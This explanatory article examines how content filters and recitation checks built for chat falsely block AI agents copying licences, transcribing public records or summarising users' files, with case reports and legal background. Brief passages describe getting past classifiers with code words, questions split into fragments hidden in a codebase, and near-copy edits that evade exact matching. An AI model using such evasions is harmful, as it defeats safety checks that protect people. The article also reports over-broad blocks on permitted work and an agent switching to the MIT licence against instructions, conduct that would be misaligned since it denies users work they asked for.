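# How content filters built for chat misfire on the files, web pages and tool results that AI agents read

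## How agents read text, and where content filters check it

In September 2025 a programmer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add the GPL v3.0, a standard open-source licence, to a software project. The service stopped the agent as it began creating the file and gave the message "Output blocked by content filtering policy", as the user mccoyb reported in *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*.

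Companies that offer language models also run content filters, which are separate programs that check text for forbidden subjects, such as help with weapons or malware, and for long copies of existing works. Their basic design comes from chat, where a person types a question and reads the model's answer. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. Much of the text it handles comes from files, web pages and command output that the user may never have seen. This text can set off the filters even when nobody asked for anything forbidden.

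### One task, request by request

A language model cannot open or save a file itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, the developer's program runs the operation, and the program sends the outcome back as a tool result. If a user tells an agent to copy the licence file from an old project into a new one, and the agent has one tool for reading files and another for writing them, the program calls the model three times.

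| Request | What the model receives | What the model generates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The list of tools and the user's instruction | A call to the file-reading tool, with the path of the old licence |
| 2 | All of that again, plus the call and the licence text as a tool result | A call to the file-writing tool, with the new path and the whole licence text as an argument |
| 3 | All of that again, plus the second call and a short confirmation | A sentence telling the user that the file is in place |

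The user typed one line, but the GPL's more than five thousand words appear in request 2 as text the model read, in the response to request 2 as text the model generated, and twice in request 3. An operating system copies a file without interpreting its text, but an agent that uses a file-writing tool has to generate the whole text again. A program that monitors the model's output therefore receives the same kind of stream as it would if the model were answering a question.

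Text repeats in the middle column because the model keeps no memory between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation each time, and OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless". Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers. Anthropic's version, message threads, entered beta on 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, and lets later requests carry only the new messages. The model still has to process the old text, and OpenAI bills every earlier token (a word or a piece of one) in a stored chain as input again.

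An agent's context is all the text the model is given for one request. If the agent opens a web page early in a forty-request job, the page stays in the context until the job ends or the program trims the history. Whether a filter scores the page again with each request depends on the service. Microsoft says in its documentation for the older version of its Foundry platform that the default harm check covers the latest "user" content. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks on some recent models cover everything the model reads.

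Developers also cannot always clean the text before the model reads it. When an agent uses Anthropic's own web search or web fetch, Anthropic's servers run the tool and normally pass the result to the model before the developer's program receives anything.

### Where the checks sit

An input check runs before the model generates any text. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, when the filter blocks a prompt, the reply includes the reason in a field reserved for prompt feedback. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the model's reply through a group of classification models. In chat, the prompt is mostly what the user typed, but in an agent task it also includes tool results from the second request onwards.

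A harm classifier, a separate model that scores text for a forbidden category, can keep working while the main model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one such design from Anthropic. Its "exchange classifier" first scores the prompt alone. It then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model produces them, each time together with the preceding conversation, so it can stop a response partway through. To save computation, the production version first runs a small probe on all traffic, which reads the main model's internal activations and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage. The paper's classifiers target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and filters for other subjects may work differently.

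Recitation checks look for long matches with existing published or protected text, whatever its subject. Google stops generation for "potential recitation" and clears the response. Anthropic says in *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* that such errors "generally" come from its efforts to stop Claude from replicating existing material. A recitation check is therefore the likely cause of the block in the licence case, though other causes are possible.

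The model can also decline on its own, in ordinary text, with no filter involved. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists these refusals separately from classifier blocks and from input and copyright validation errors. The difference matters because a model can take an explanation into account, for instance that an alarming file is a test sample for a virus scanner, while a check that looks for matching passages cannot.

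Microsoft's current Foundry platform has four places where a control can scan text: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output. The two tool checkpoints are in preview and exist only for agents, and an administrator has to configure them. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence control on user input and output but none on its tools, so its tool calls and tool responses aren't scanned for violence. The same news article, returned by a tool, could therefore go unscanned in one company's deployment and stop the agent in another's.

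### Three routes from reading to a block

Text that an agent has only read can cause a block in three ways. The simplest is a scan on arrival, in which the service scores the tool result as part of the input and stops the request because of what the text contains. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that a classifier refusal can come before any output. Something in the input must have triggered such a refusal, but not necessarily the tool result, because the input also includes the user's instruction and the rest of the history.

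Text can also act as context that changes how a classifier judges what the model writes next. Attackers had persuaded models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and the answers looked harmless unless read alongside the prompt that set up the code words. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which considers both sides together. The same mechanism could plausibly lead a classifier to judge innocent work more harshly. For example, a three-line bug fix may score differently beside a file full of exploit code than it does alone. This is an inference from the design, and how often it happens would have to be measured.

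A classifier can't simply ignore files, because that would leave open an attack that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Attackers split a harmful question into fragments, hid the fragments as functions in a codebase, and told the model to reassemble the question and answer it.

In the remaining route, the model copies text it has read into an answer, a file or a tool argument, and an output filter checks the copy like any other output. A recitation check can flag the copy because of the length of the match, as it might in request 2 of the example above. A harm classifier can flag it because of its content, for example when an agent drafting an incident report quotes the malicious script it found on a server.

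Output filtering, in the strict sense, is a check that stops text the model is generating, and only context and copying involve it. Scanning text when it arrives is input filtering, even if the user sees the same notice.

User reports often don't show how a file's contents led to a block. In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes telling an agent to repair files saved in the wrong character encoding. The agent found more than 160 of them and was blocked for violating Anthropic's usage policy as it began the repair. Something in the files may have triggered a scan when the agent read them, affected how a classifier scored the edits, or triggered a filter when it reappeared in the rewritten files. The timing of the block is consistent with all three.

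Mike Loukides wrote in O'Reilly Radar that for a couple of months he had Claude read about a dozen technology sites each day and produce a digest, until one day the routine stopped working. He blames the latest safeguards on frontier models. A change in the filters would explain the sudden stop, but so would something in that day's articles, and it isn't known how either would have stopped the routine.

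### What holds in chat and fails here

A chat filter can usually assume that the user wrote the input. If someone types a question about making a nerve agent, the question is evidence of what that person wants. A web page on the subject in an agent's search results is much weaker evidence, because the user may not know it is there. Anthropic notes on its engineering blog that tool servers, third-party plugins and web search bring in content from sources the developer does not control.

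The format of a request can hide where its text came from. Some interfaces give tool results their own role, but the Claude API places them inside "user" messages, in blocks marked as tool results, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. A filter that checked only the role would attribute a stranger's web page to the user, while one that also checked the block type could avoid this mistake. On Microsoft's older platform, developers must mark a document inside a prompt with delimiters before the service can run its optional document checks, such as the one for hidden instructions.

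Chat filters also assume that a person reads the output, but much of an agent's output goes to a program. Providers define output differently. Microsoft defines it as the final completion returned to the user and has a separate checkpoint for data on its way to a tool, whereas in Anthropic's interface a tool call is part of the model's response. The licence block came just as the agent was creating a file, which suggests that the filter covered text on its way to a tool. Text that goes back to the disk it came from poses little risk of teaching a person something dangerous, but there is still some reason to check it, since a program can run a script from that disk.

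The third assumption is that when a model outputs a long passage of published text, it is reciting the passage from its training. This is true of a chat model that produces three pages of a book the user has not pasted in. Anthropic's explanation of its error message is consistent with this assumption, since it states that Claude's purpose is to generate new content rather than reproduce existing content. But an agent can also copy long passages from its context, and the output matches the published text either way. A filter that receives only the output can't distinguish the two cases because it lacks provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from.

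In the licence case, the agent was probably writing from memory, as a model does in chat, because it had tried to download the GPL and failed. When mccoyb pasted the licence into the prompt, the agent created the file. Knowing the source of a text would not settle every copyright question, because an agent can also fetch a protected article and reproduce it in full, and a provider may well want to stop that too.

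### False positives and deliberately broad rules

A false positive here means a block on text or a task that the filter's own policy permits. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic calls that model's safeguards "intentionally broad". They cover a large fraction of the biology questions that Anthropic considers dual-use (useful for both good and harm), and Anthropic tells users to expect high rates of fallback (the transfer of a blocked request to another model) in cybersecurity. If a toxicologist's agent is blocked under this policy while reading papers for a drug project, the block is not a false positive, even though the work is legitimate and the block is a nuisance. The block in the encoding repair was a false positive if the 160 files held ordinary code.

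The two are hard to separate when the policy is loose or changing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, and described the change as a substantial reduction in false positives. But the figure counts fallbacks, so the drop could reflect a narrower rule as well as better detection.

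Whether the filter was wrong to block the licence depends on which of Anthropic's stated reasons one takes as the policy. The block was correct if the aim is to prevent the reproduction of existing material, but it was a false positive if the aim is to prevent infringement, because the GPL's opening lines allow anyone to distribute verbatim copies. Anthropic acknowledges that some people get the error without intending to replicate anything.

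Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system flagged 0.05% of traffic, and Anthropic presents the same figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries. False positives can't make up a larger share of traffic than the flag rate, but counting them would require someone to label the flagged exchanges. For agents, it also matters whether a rate is measured per request or per task. If each request had a 0.05% chance of being blocked, and requests were independent, a task of 200 requests would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. But requests within a task share most of their text, so a few tasks would probably have many blocks and most would have none.

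## How recitation checks detect copied text

GitHub used the word "recitation" as early as 2021, in a study of how often its coding assistant, Copilot, quoted code from its training data. GitHub (2021) searched 453,780 Python suggestions that employees had received in an internal trial for sequences of words in the same order as in the training code, counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. Later designs also match sequences in order, but fast enough to check text while the model is still generating it.

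### Runs, hits and thresholds

A recitation check cuts the output into overlapping runs of a fixed length, k, measured in words, tokens or characters. Suppose k is five words and the model has written "Everyone is permitted to copy and distribute verbatim copies", a phrase from the opening of the GPL. The first run is "Everyone is permitted to copy" and the second is "is permitted to copy and". The phrase has nine words, so it gives five runs. In general, n words give n − k + 1 runs.

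The program then looks up each run in an index of protected or public text. If m consecutive k-word runs match the same indexed passage, the output shares k + m − 1 consecutive words with it. To block copies of L words or more, a service therefore acts after L − k + 1 consecutive matches. With five-word runs and a limit of 20 words, that is 16 matches.

A small k produces many hits on stock phrases, but the check misses any copy shorter than k. L is more of a policy choice, since it sets how much copying the service tolerates. Programs often simplify the text before looking it up, for example by removing spaces or capitalization. Copilot's filter ignores whitespace, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), so changing only the indentation of copied code doesn't prevent a match.

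### Exact indexes and Bloom filters

An exact index keeps the original text. One common form, the suffix array, lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The program finds a run of text by repeatedly halving the section of the list it needs to search. This takes about 40 steps for a collection of 800 billion characters. The list alone fills roughly 4 terabytes, but the index gives the exact length and source of a match, so the service can look up the work's owner or licence.

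A Bloom filter is far smaller because it stores no text, only a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, the program uses several hash functions to compute positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, it computes the positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the run is certainly not in the collection. If all are 1, the run is probably in it, but other runs may have set those bits.

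The size of the filter depends on how many of these false matches its designer accepts. For N runs and a false-match rate p, the filter needs −N ln(p) / (ln 2)² bits. At p = 1% that is about 9.6 bits per run, so a filter for a million runs takes up 1.2 megabytes and uses seven hash functions. Storing the runs sets just over half the bits to 1, so for a run from outside the collection, the chance that all seven hash functions point to a 1 is about 0.52⁷, or 1%.

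At a 1% false-match rate, about ten of the 991 ten-token runs in an original 1,000-token text would match by chance. A service that blocked on a single hit would therefore stop almost every long answer. Chance matches would almost never trigger a rule that requires 20 hits in a row, so they are an unlikely cause of blocks where a provider does require a long match.

### What exact matching catches and misses

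In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built MemFree to test how much a filter of this kind achieves when it checks each token during generation instead of stopping the finished text. Before the model adds a token, MemFree combines it with the previous nine and looks up this run of ten in a Bloom filter of the training data. If the run is there, MemFree rules out that token and the model picks another.

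The training data was about 800 gigabytes, but the filter took up only 1.6 gigabytes because it held only runs of text that occurred at least ten times. A single processor core could do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds. The largest model tested continued more than 12,000 training passages word for word without MemFree and four with it. Those four were too rare in the training data to be in the filter. But the models still produced near-copies with small changes in spelling, spacing or wording, so exact matching is easy to get around.

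The filter also matched a lot of ordinary text. The researchers ran it over the reference answers of standard language benchmarks, which were not written to copy other text. Among summaries of US bills, 89% contained at least one run from the filter, although only 3% of their runs matched. Some of the matches were names of statutes. In a set of Russian texts, 43% of the runs matched. The model's vocabulary comes from English and splits Russian words into many small tokens, so ten tokens cover very little text.

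Ippolito and colleagues suggest requiring longer runs of matching text and using a more accurate filter as remedies. They also suggest exempting collections that a company is willing to let its model reproduce, such as Wikipedia and legal documents. Such an exemption could have let the GPL through without changing the matching method.

Catching near-copies requires fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two passages are. One measure counts the single-character edits needed to turn one passage into the other and divides by the length of the longer. Another, the BLEU score, measures how many one- to four-word sequences two texts share. When the researchers counted any BLEU score above 0.75 as a match, they found up to twice as much memorized text as with exact matching. But they warned against simply adopting this threshold for a filter, because it could flag too much innocent text. Fuzzy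 matching would help a service catch a lightly altered song, but it would also catch more of an agent's edits to existing files, since an edited file is a near-copy of the original.

### What providers publish about their checks

GitHub has moved from blocking matches towards identifying their sources. In June 2022 it gave Copilot users the option to block suggestions that matched public code over 150 characters or more, but that November it wrote that this "doesn't address all use cases". GitHub (2023) then announced a test version that lists the repositories where the matching code appears, with their licences. According to GitHub's current documentation, some Copilot products cannot block matches and only give references. When Copilot's cloud agent produces matching code, GitHub records the match in the session log with a link to the details.

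Three other companies document their checks in varying detail. The main pages are Google's developer reference *GenerateContentResponse*, Microsoft's guide to protected-material detection and its accompanying *Quickstart*, and Anthropic's help page on blocked output.

| Check | Text it compares against | Published length | What comes back after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not published | Not published | An error message |
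| Google | "Copyrighted material" in the training data, with no list | Not published | The finish reason RECITATION; there are also fields for the position, web address and licence of a match |
| Microsoft, text | Lyrics, news, recipes and pages on webmd.com | More than 11 words of lyrics; more than 200 characters of news or webmd.com; 40 characters of creative writing in a recipe | "True" or "false" |
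| Microsoft, code | GitHub code up to 6 April 2023 | Not published | A flag |
| GitHub Copilot | All public repositories on GitHub, refreshed every few months | About 150 characters | A withheld suggestion, or a link to the matching code and its licence |

The choice of index matters at least as much as the length. Microsoft's published description of its text check lists four categories of text, and software licences aren't among them, so an agent could copy the GPL without being blocked but not three sentences of a newspaper article. The code check is less predictable, because many GitHub repositories contain a licence file and Microsoft doesn't specify whether its index includes them. The text check exempts works in the public domain, but Microsoft doesn't explain how the check recognises them. Microsoft also bans news passages that are "substantially similar" to an article but doesn't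 publish a measure of similarity.

Copilot's 150 characters can include the user's own code, because GitHub compares the suggestion together with the code around it. If a programmer has already typed most of a well-known function, a suggestion of a few words could complete the match. GitHub reports that matches typically occur in fewer than 1% of suggestions. This figure is a poor guide to agents that move whole files, because they repeat existing text far more often than a tool that completes a line. GitHub's 2022 description also covered "near matches" but didn't define them.

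Google tells developers very little about the check until a match occurs. Citation fields can accompany returned text, so a match does not always lead to a block, but Google doesn't publish the rule that decides. Anthropic's page gives no method, index or threshold. It says that these errors involve no judgement about whether the content is proper, and that people who repeatedly try to elicit copyrighted content may lose their accounts. It does not explain how Anthropic distinguishes those people from users whose agents keep copying files.

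None of the four companies documents a step that compares the output with the text the model was given in the same request.

### The legal motive

The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 (*Concord v. Anthropic*), objecting both to the use of song lyrics in training and to Claude's reproducing them for users. Anthropic replied that it had always had guardrails and that any failure would have been "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'", as quoted in TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

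Judge Eumi Lee signed a binding order on 2 January 2025 that resolved part of that dispute. Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and apply consistent ones to the text input and output of new models and products. It may change them only if the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". The publishers can report lyrics that get through, and Anthropic must then investigate and either say when and how it will fix the problem or state that it won't. The order does not describe how the guardrails work, but if the check that stopped the GPL is one of them, Anthropic can relax it only within these terms.

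The publishers and Anthropic still disagree about when the guardrails began. The publishers say Anthropic added them only after the lawsuit, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says in its motion that it has long used them and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is against the law. The court heard the motions on 21 October 2026 and had not ruled by 24 October.

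A second case shows how a working filter can help a company in court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books for training. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had paired each public model with software that filtered user inputs and model outputs. "As a result", the court wrote, the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached users, and it held that the training was fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, also mentions the software. The music publishers now argue that their case is different because they can show infringing output and the book authors did not.

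These cases give providers good reason to set a low threshold for blocking text and accept false positives. Missing a song may land a provider in court, where the publishers are suing over 499 works, whereas blocking a software licence leads to a customer complaint. None of the filings shows how Anthropic chose its threshold.

The lawsuits are mainly about text that models recall from training. The publishers' motion groups the disputed outputs under direct requests for lyrics, other types of prompts, and "new" lyrics based on existing songs, and none of these headings refers to text that a user or a tool supplied. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the court in *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* (2024) that the company did not build Claude to function simply as a source of existing material. He also listed editing and rewriting large amounts of text from documents among Claude's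 capabilities. Careful editing leaves most of a document unchanged, so the edited text will regularly contain long matches with the original.

### Why the check can't tell recall from copying

The basic rule can be written in one line:

**Block output y if y contains at least L consecutive characters from index D.**

The rule doesn't use the context, so its result is the same whether the model recalled a passage or copied it from a file. Better hash functions or a more complete index would not change this.

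Suppose an agent has to regenerate the full text of a 35,000-character licence, about the length of the GPL, to copy it to a new folder. The output filter blocks any match of 150 characters or more with an index of public code that includes the licence.

The copy has 34,851 overlapping runs of 150 characters, and all of them are in the index. The agent completes the first run after writing about 0.4% of the file. A filter that checks the text as it streams would stop the agent at that point, while one that checks the finished output would discard the licence only after the agent had written all of it.

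Raising the threshold would not help. A limit of 1,000 or even 30,000 characters would still block the licence, and a limit above 35,000 would let through almost any song, news article or short story. The more of the file the agent copies correctly, the longer the match, so the rule penalises the agent for doing what the user asked. To pass the original 150-character check, the agent would have to make at least 233 changes to the licence, whose terms forbid changing it.

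MemFree would let the model copy the licence but force it to change about one token in every ten. This is arguably worse than blocking the copy, because the user would get a licence with several hundred alterations and no error message.

A long file can trigger the check even if very little of it is in the index. The recommended GPL notice for the top of each source file is several hundred characters long. An agent that rewrites a file with this notice exceeds a 150-character limit before it reaches the first line of the program, even if the rest of the code is original.

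Some designs include the context in the check, which makes a match more likely. MemFree's first lookup combines nine tokens of the prompt with the first new token, and Copilot checks the surrounding code along with its suggestion. If a user supplies half of a well-known text, the model may trigger a match by adding only a few words of the other half.

The check's label can then mislead people about where the text came from. Google's reference describes flagged passages as "recited" from copyrighted material in the training data. A developer got the RECITATION error while extracting text from documents on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, and a reply in Martin_Phee's *RECITATION just started out the blue* gave the same explanation. The model may instead have copied every word from those documents.

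Often nobody could tell whether a model copied text from memory or from a file in its context. When Ippolito and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 the first 100 words of 42 open-source licences, it continued 30 of them closely from memory. If a model like this also had the licence file in its context, it could produce the same text from either source.

It is also uncertain whether Anthropic's check follows the basic rule. In the licence case from September 2025, the agent succeeded after mccoyb pasted the GPL into the prompt. A strict output check should have blocked that copy too, if the agent wrote it out in the same way. Anthropic may already take the context into account, or the agent may have saved the file by a route the check didn't cover, but one report isn't enough to tell.

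The basic rule doesn't check whether the copied text was in the model's context, though in principle this is easy to do. The service already holds the whole context when the model writes its output, so a rule that exempts text found there would need only a second lookup, against a much smaller index.

### Supplied text can still be protected

A serious objection to such an exemption is that the text in the context may itself be protected. If an agent fetches a subscribers-only article and posts it on a public website, the publisher loses as much as if the model had recited the article from memory. Microsoft's 200-character limit for news makes no exception for this case, and an exception would be hard to justify.

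Anthropic takes a strict view of user-supplied text in the system prompts for its consumer apps, which are instructions to the model rather than output filters. Willison (2026) compared these prompts in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 tells the model not to reproduce lyrics, even when the user pastes them in line by line and describes the song as their own. Anthropic doesn't publish the equivalent for Claude Code, but the consumer prompt shows that the company is unwilling to treat a user's claim of ownership as permission.

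The objection is weaker when users paste in the text themselves. A user who pastes in a song's full lyrics already has them and gains little from a second copy. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic argues in the *Concord* case that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer. If the court agrees, responsibility for misusing pasted text would fall mainly on the user. Text that an agent finds on the web is a harder case, because the user may never have had lawful access to it.

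Where a text came from and whether anyone may copy it are separate questions:

| | Copying is allowed | Copying needs someone else's permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalled from training** | An agent writes the GPL from memory | A user asks for the lyrics of a recent song |
| **Copied from the context** | An agent moves a licence file to a new folder | An agent reposts a subscribers-only article |

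A check that only measures the length of a match blocks all four cases if the texts are in its index. Comparing the output with the context would separate the two rows, and looking up the matching work's licence would partly separate the columns. Google and GitHub already attach licence information to some code matches. But no public index can cover every case. *Encountering the finishReason* describes Google's check blocking documents to which the developer had full rights, and a link to a copy on the open web could not show those rights.

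## Recitation blocks on licences, public records and users' own documents

Most of the public evidence on recitation blocks comes from developers who posted on a forum after their software stopped working. Their posts can show that a block happened and which error came back, but not how common blocks are, because developers rarely post about a licence file that saved normally. Nearly all the cases involve Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

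### Licence files in Claude Code and Cursor

In the GPL case of September 2025, Claude Code's download from the GNU project's website failed with status 429 (too many requests). When the agent then tried to write the file itself, Anthropic's API returned error 400, with type "invalid_request_error" and the message about content filtering. But the agent created the file when mccoyb pasted the licence into the prompt.

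This contrast suggests that Anthropic's check exempts text that the user supplied, but the two attempts may have differed in other ways. The agent may have written the second file in smaller pieces, or the pasted copy may have had different line breaks from the copy in Anthropic's index. The check may also give varying results, in which case trying again might have worked. Ruling these out would require repeating both versions of the request many times with the same model and recording the tool calls.

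Claude Code now retries some blocked responses. According to Anthropic's error reference, it resends a request once if the output filter stops the response before the model has finished thinking or begun any text or tool call. It does not retry when the block comes partway through a licence file. In that case the reference advises users to rephrase their message, which helps little when the file's wording is fixed.

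The AGPL, a version of the GPL with extra terms for software used over a network, caused the same trouble in 2026. In mid-January, mickdarling linked to issue 12705 in Claude Code's public repository, titled *Claude Code Unable to generate a AGPLv3 license due to content filtering policy*. The link appeared in a thread copied on frontpage, a reader for the technology forum Hacker News. According to mickdarling, the agent refused to generate AGPL licences "or modify them" in several projects. An agent normally reads a file before modifying it, so the licence would already have been in the context. If the filter stopped those edits, the exemption that the GPL case suggests either doesn't exist or doesn't cover text from files. But the only evidence is a forum comment, with no log to support it.

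mickdarling also found that Claude Code had inserted the short MIT licence against explicit instructions to use the AGPL. This is arguably worse than an error message, because the MIT licence lets other people build closed products from the code. It isn't clear whether the agent switched licences because of a block or simply made a mistake.

In May, freedomben reported in *Tell HN* that Claude had refused to add the AGPL to three separate projects, with four failures in all. The latest error was "API Error: Output blocked by content filtering policy". ClawdBytes' *Tell HN* (2026) summarised the post on 11 May. freedomben had begun to suspect that the licence was being blocked deliberately. But the filter is older than these complaints, since Anthropic had published an explanation of the error by July 2024, stating that the aim was to prevent the replication of existing material.

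The code editor Cursor passes on the same error. In *How to turn this off?* (early 2026), Chris_Drake described an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 that kept stopping during ordinary work on several unrelated projects. The error had the code ERROR_BAD_REQUEST, Anthropic's usual message and a field marking it as not retryable. When Cursor's staff asked for more context, Chris_Drake attached an 11.1 KB LICENSE.txt. Chris_Drake had also noticed that every block came while the agent was generating text that it would have made more sense to copy. Cursor's staff confirmed that the error came from Anthropic.

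The thread doesn't name the licence. However, the standard file for the Apache License 2.0 has 11,358 bytes, which is also 11.1 KB.

### A test of 13 licences

In June 2026 a Reddit user, Consistent-Aspect979, was trying to add the AGPL to a GitHub project and ended up testing a range of licences. The user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the verbatim text of each one and posted links to the conversations. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude AI Blocks Copyleft Software Licenses* gives the title of the original r/Anthropic post as *Anthropic Hard-Blocks Certain Copyleft Licenses*. The fullest account is gentic.news' *Anthropic Blocks Claude from Outputting GPL, Apache, 7 Other Licenses*, an AI-generated article.

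Copyleft licences, unlike permissive ones, require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms, at least for the files they changed. The table shows the test results with the approximate length of each standard text.

| Licence | Characters | Copyleft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL-3 | 35,000 | Yes | Blocked |
| AGPL-3 | 34,500 | Yes | Blocked |
| SSPL | 30,000 | Yes | Blocked |
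| LGPL-2.1 | 26,500 | Yes | Blocked |
| MPL-2.0 | 16,700 | Yes | Blocked |
| EPL-2.0 | 14,200 | Yes | Blocked |
| Apache 2.0 | 11,400 | No | Blocked |
| BSL (Business Source License) | 4,000 | No | Blocked |
| BSD-3 | 1,500 | No | Passed |
| BSD-2 | 1,300 | No | Passed |
| Unlicense | 1,200 | No | Passed |
| MIT | 1,100 | No | Passed |
| WTFPL | 500 | No | Passed |

The rule "Claude blocks copyleft" matches eleven of the thirteen results. The exceptions are Apache 2.0, which is permissive, and the Business Source License, which limits commercial use for some years but isn't copyleft. The Reddit post also suggests that Anthropic may block licences that prevent commercial use, but the GPL and Apache licences were blocked and both allow it.

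Licence length explains all thirteen results, with a cut-off anywhere between 1,500 and 4,000 characters. This explanation is also consistent with Anthropic's stated aim, which is unrelated to a licence's terms. The BSL may be an exception, because "BSL" is also the standard identifier of the Boost Software License, which is short and permissive. gentic.news describes the BSL as a restriction on cloud providers, which fits only the Business Source License. If the user tested Boost instead, length would not explain that result either.

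But a simple length limit has its own problem, because the MIT licence is more than seven times as long as the 150 characters at which GitHub's filter acts. Either Anthropic's limit is much higher, or the company has left the most common short licences out of its index. A better test would be to ask for only the first 1,000 characters of the GPL, which a length limit should allow and a ban on copyleft should block.

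It is also uncertain whether a filter produced all eight blocks. gentic.news quotes one response as "I'm not able to reproduce the full license text verbatim", which reads like a refusal by the model itself. A model that avoids long verbatim passages would produce much the same table without an output filter, so the test shows only which texts Claude would not deliver.

Two other explanations have even less support. gentic.news speculates that reproducing a copyleft licence might bind Anthropic to its terms, but writing out a licence doesn't place anything under it. In the GPL thread, the Hacker News user daemonologist wondered whether Anthropic wanted to stop agents from accidentally relicensing a company's code. But such a guardrail would also have to cover the MIT licence, which gives away more rights than the GPL, and Claude produced the MIT licence in the test. Another commenter there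 recalled Claude Code trying to put the MIT licence on a proprietary project.

### Public records and published recordings in Gemini

Licences are a poor test of copying from the context because models have memorised the common ones. The Gemini cases are more informative because in many of them the model was transcribing a document.

In or before December 2024, the developer Martin_Phee was using Gemini 1.5 Flash to extract text from PDFs on the US Food and Drug Administration's website. The developer had processed about 24,000 of them, including 3,000 in one day without a problem. The next day, many requests ended with the finish reason RECITATION, although the prompt had not changed. A steady low error rate is unlikely to explain this, because even a 0.1% chance of a block per document would leave only about a 5% chance of 3,000 clean results in a row. Google may have changed the check,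 or the new batch of documents may have been different.

Google's API cited a patent application as the source of the text, but Martin_Phee wasn't using that application. A company may well describe a product in similar words to a regulator and to a patent office. If so, an accurate copy of the regulator's document would match the patent application, and the API would cite the application because that was the version in Google's index.

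*Recitation Error Issue w/ Audio* provides better evidence of a change on Google's side. A developer transcribing public recordings with Gemini got a RECITATION error on every retry of one file. Another user reported a similar problem with "Arthur the Rat", a recording from the Dictionary of American Regional English. Gemini had transcribed the file for some time, then one day stopped, although the file hadn't changed. The recording was useful for counting transcription errors because a correct transcript was already public, but that also meant an accurate transcription would match published text.

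The developer in *Encountering the finishReason* told the model in the prompt that the company had the rights to the documents and that the task was optical character recognition, the conversion of page images into text. The developer also required the output to follow a fixed data format. The blocks continued, as one would expect if the check applies only to the output.

Another developer asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to parse and categorise job descriptions, and about 95% of the requests failed. In the same thread, *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, users reported blocks on prompts that contained no document to copy. One prompt asked for the numbers from 1 to 100 as words, another for a list of 30 cities, and a third for a short PHP function that creates a table of users. The numbers have one correct answer and the function has a few conventional ones, so a model will produce existing text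 even if it works them out from scratch. The PHP prompt worked on the Gemini website, which suggests that Google applied different checks there.

### Users' own files

*Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* describes a developer who tried to query and summarise files, all their own, with File Search, a Gemini tool that retrieves passages from uploaded files. The same prompt failed every time, returning an empty response with the finish reason RECITATION.

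None of the 770 tokens were for an answer, although the developer thought the count was high enough for a full one. The prompt accounted for 24 tokens, tool use for 162 and the model's thinking for 584. The response doesn't show whether the model had begun to quote a file or had written something from memory.

Legal documents have caused similar trouble. In *finishReason* (June 2026), Daniel described a legal assistant built on Gemini 3 Flash that summarises contracts, leases and court reports uploaded by its users. In one case, Google cut off the response to a 255,707-token prompt after 347 tokens, with a message that the output "may contain material that resembles existing copyrighted works". Daniel objected that these were the users' own documents. But many leases share the same standard clauses, so a summary that quotes one could match thousands of published copies even if the user owns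 the lease. Daniel's program was streaming the response, which a user in the older thread had recommended to reduce blocks.

Recitation blocks on accounting records are harder to explain. *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* includes a log from 18 June 2026, in which an auditing program asked Gemini to label 2,692 combinations of account and description. The program split them into six requests of up to 500 entries. One request, with 58,851 prompt tokens, came back three times with the finish reason RECITATION and no output tokens.

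The program then split the request in half. One half, with 35,274 tokens, also failed three times, while the log contains no error for the other. The program split the failed half again, and both quarters, each with about 23,500 tokens, failed three times as well. In all, the filter blocked twelve attempts in under eight minutes.

The poster noted that two other large requests had succeeded. These used the same instructions and list of labels, so the shared material was not enough to cause a block. A single entry also can't explain why both quarters failed. Ippolito and colleagues had found that a check based on short runs of tokens flagged a lot of ordinary Russian text, and something similar might happen with Chinese, the language of the log.

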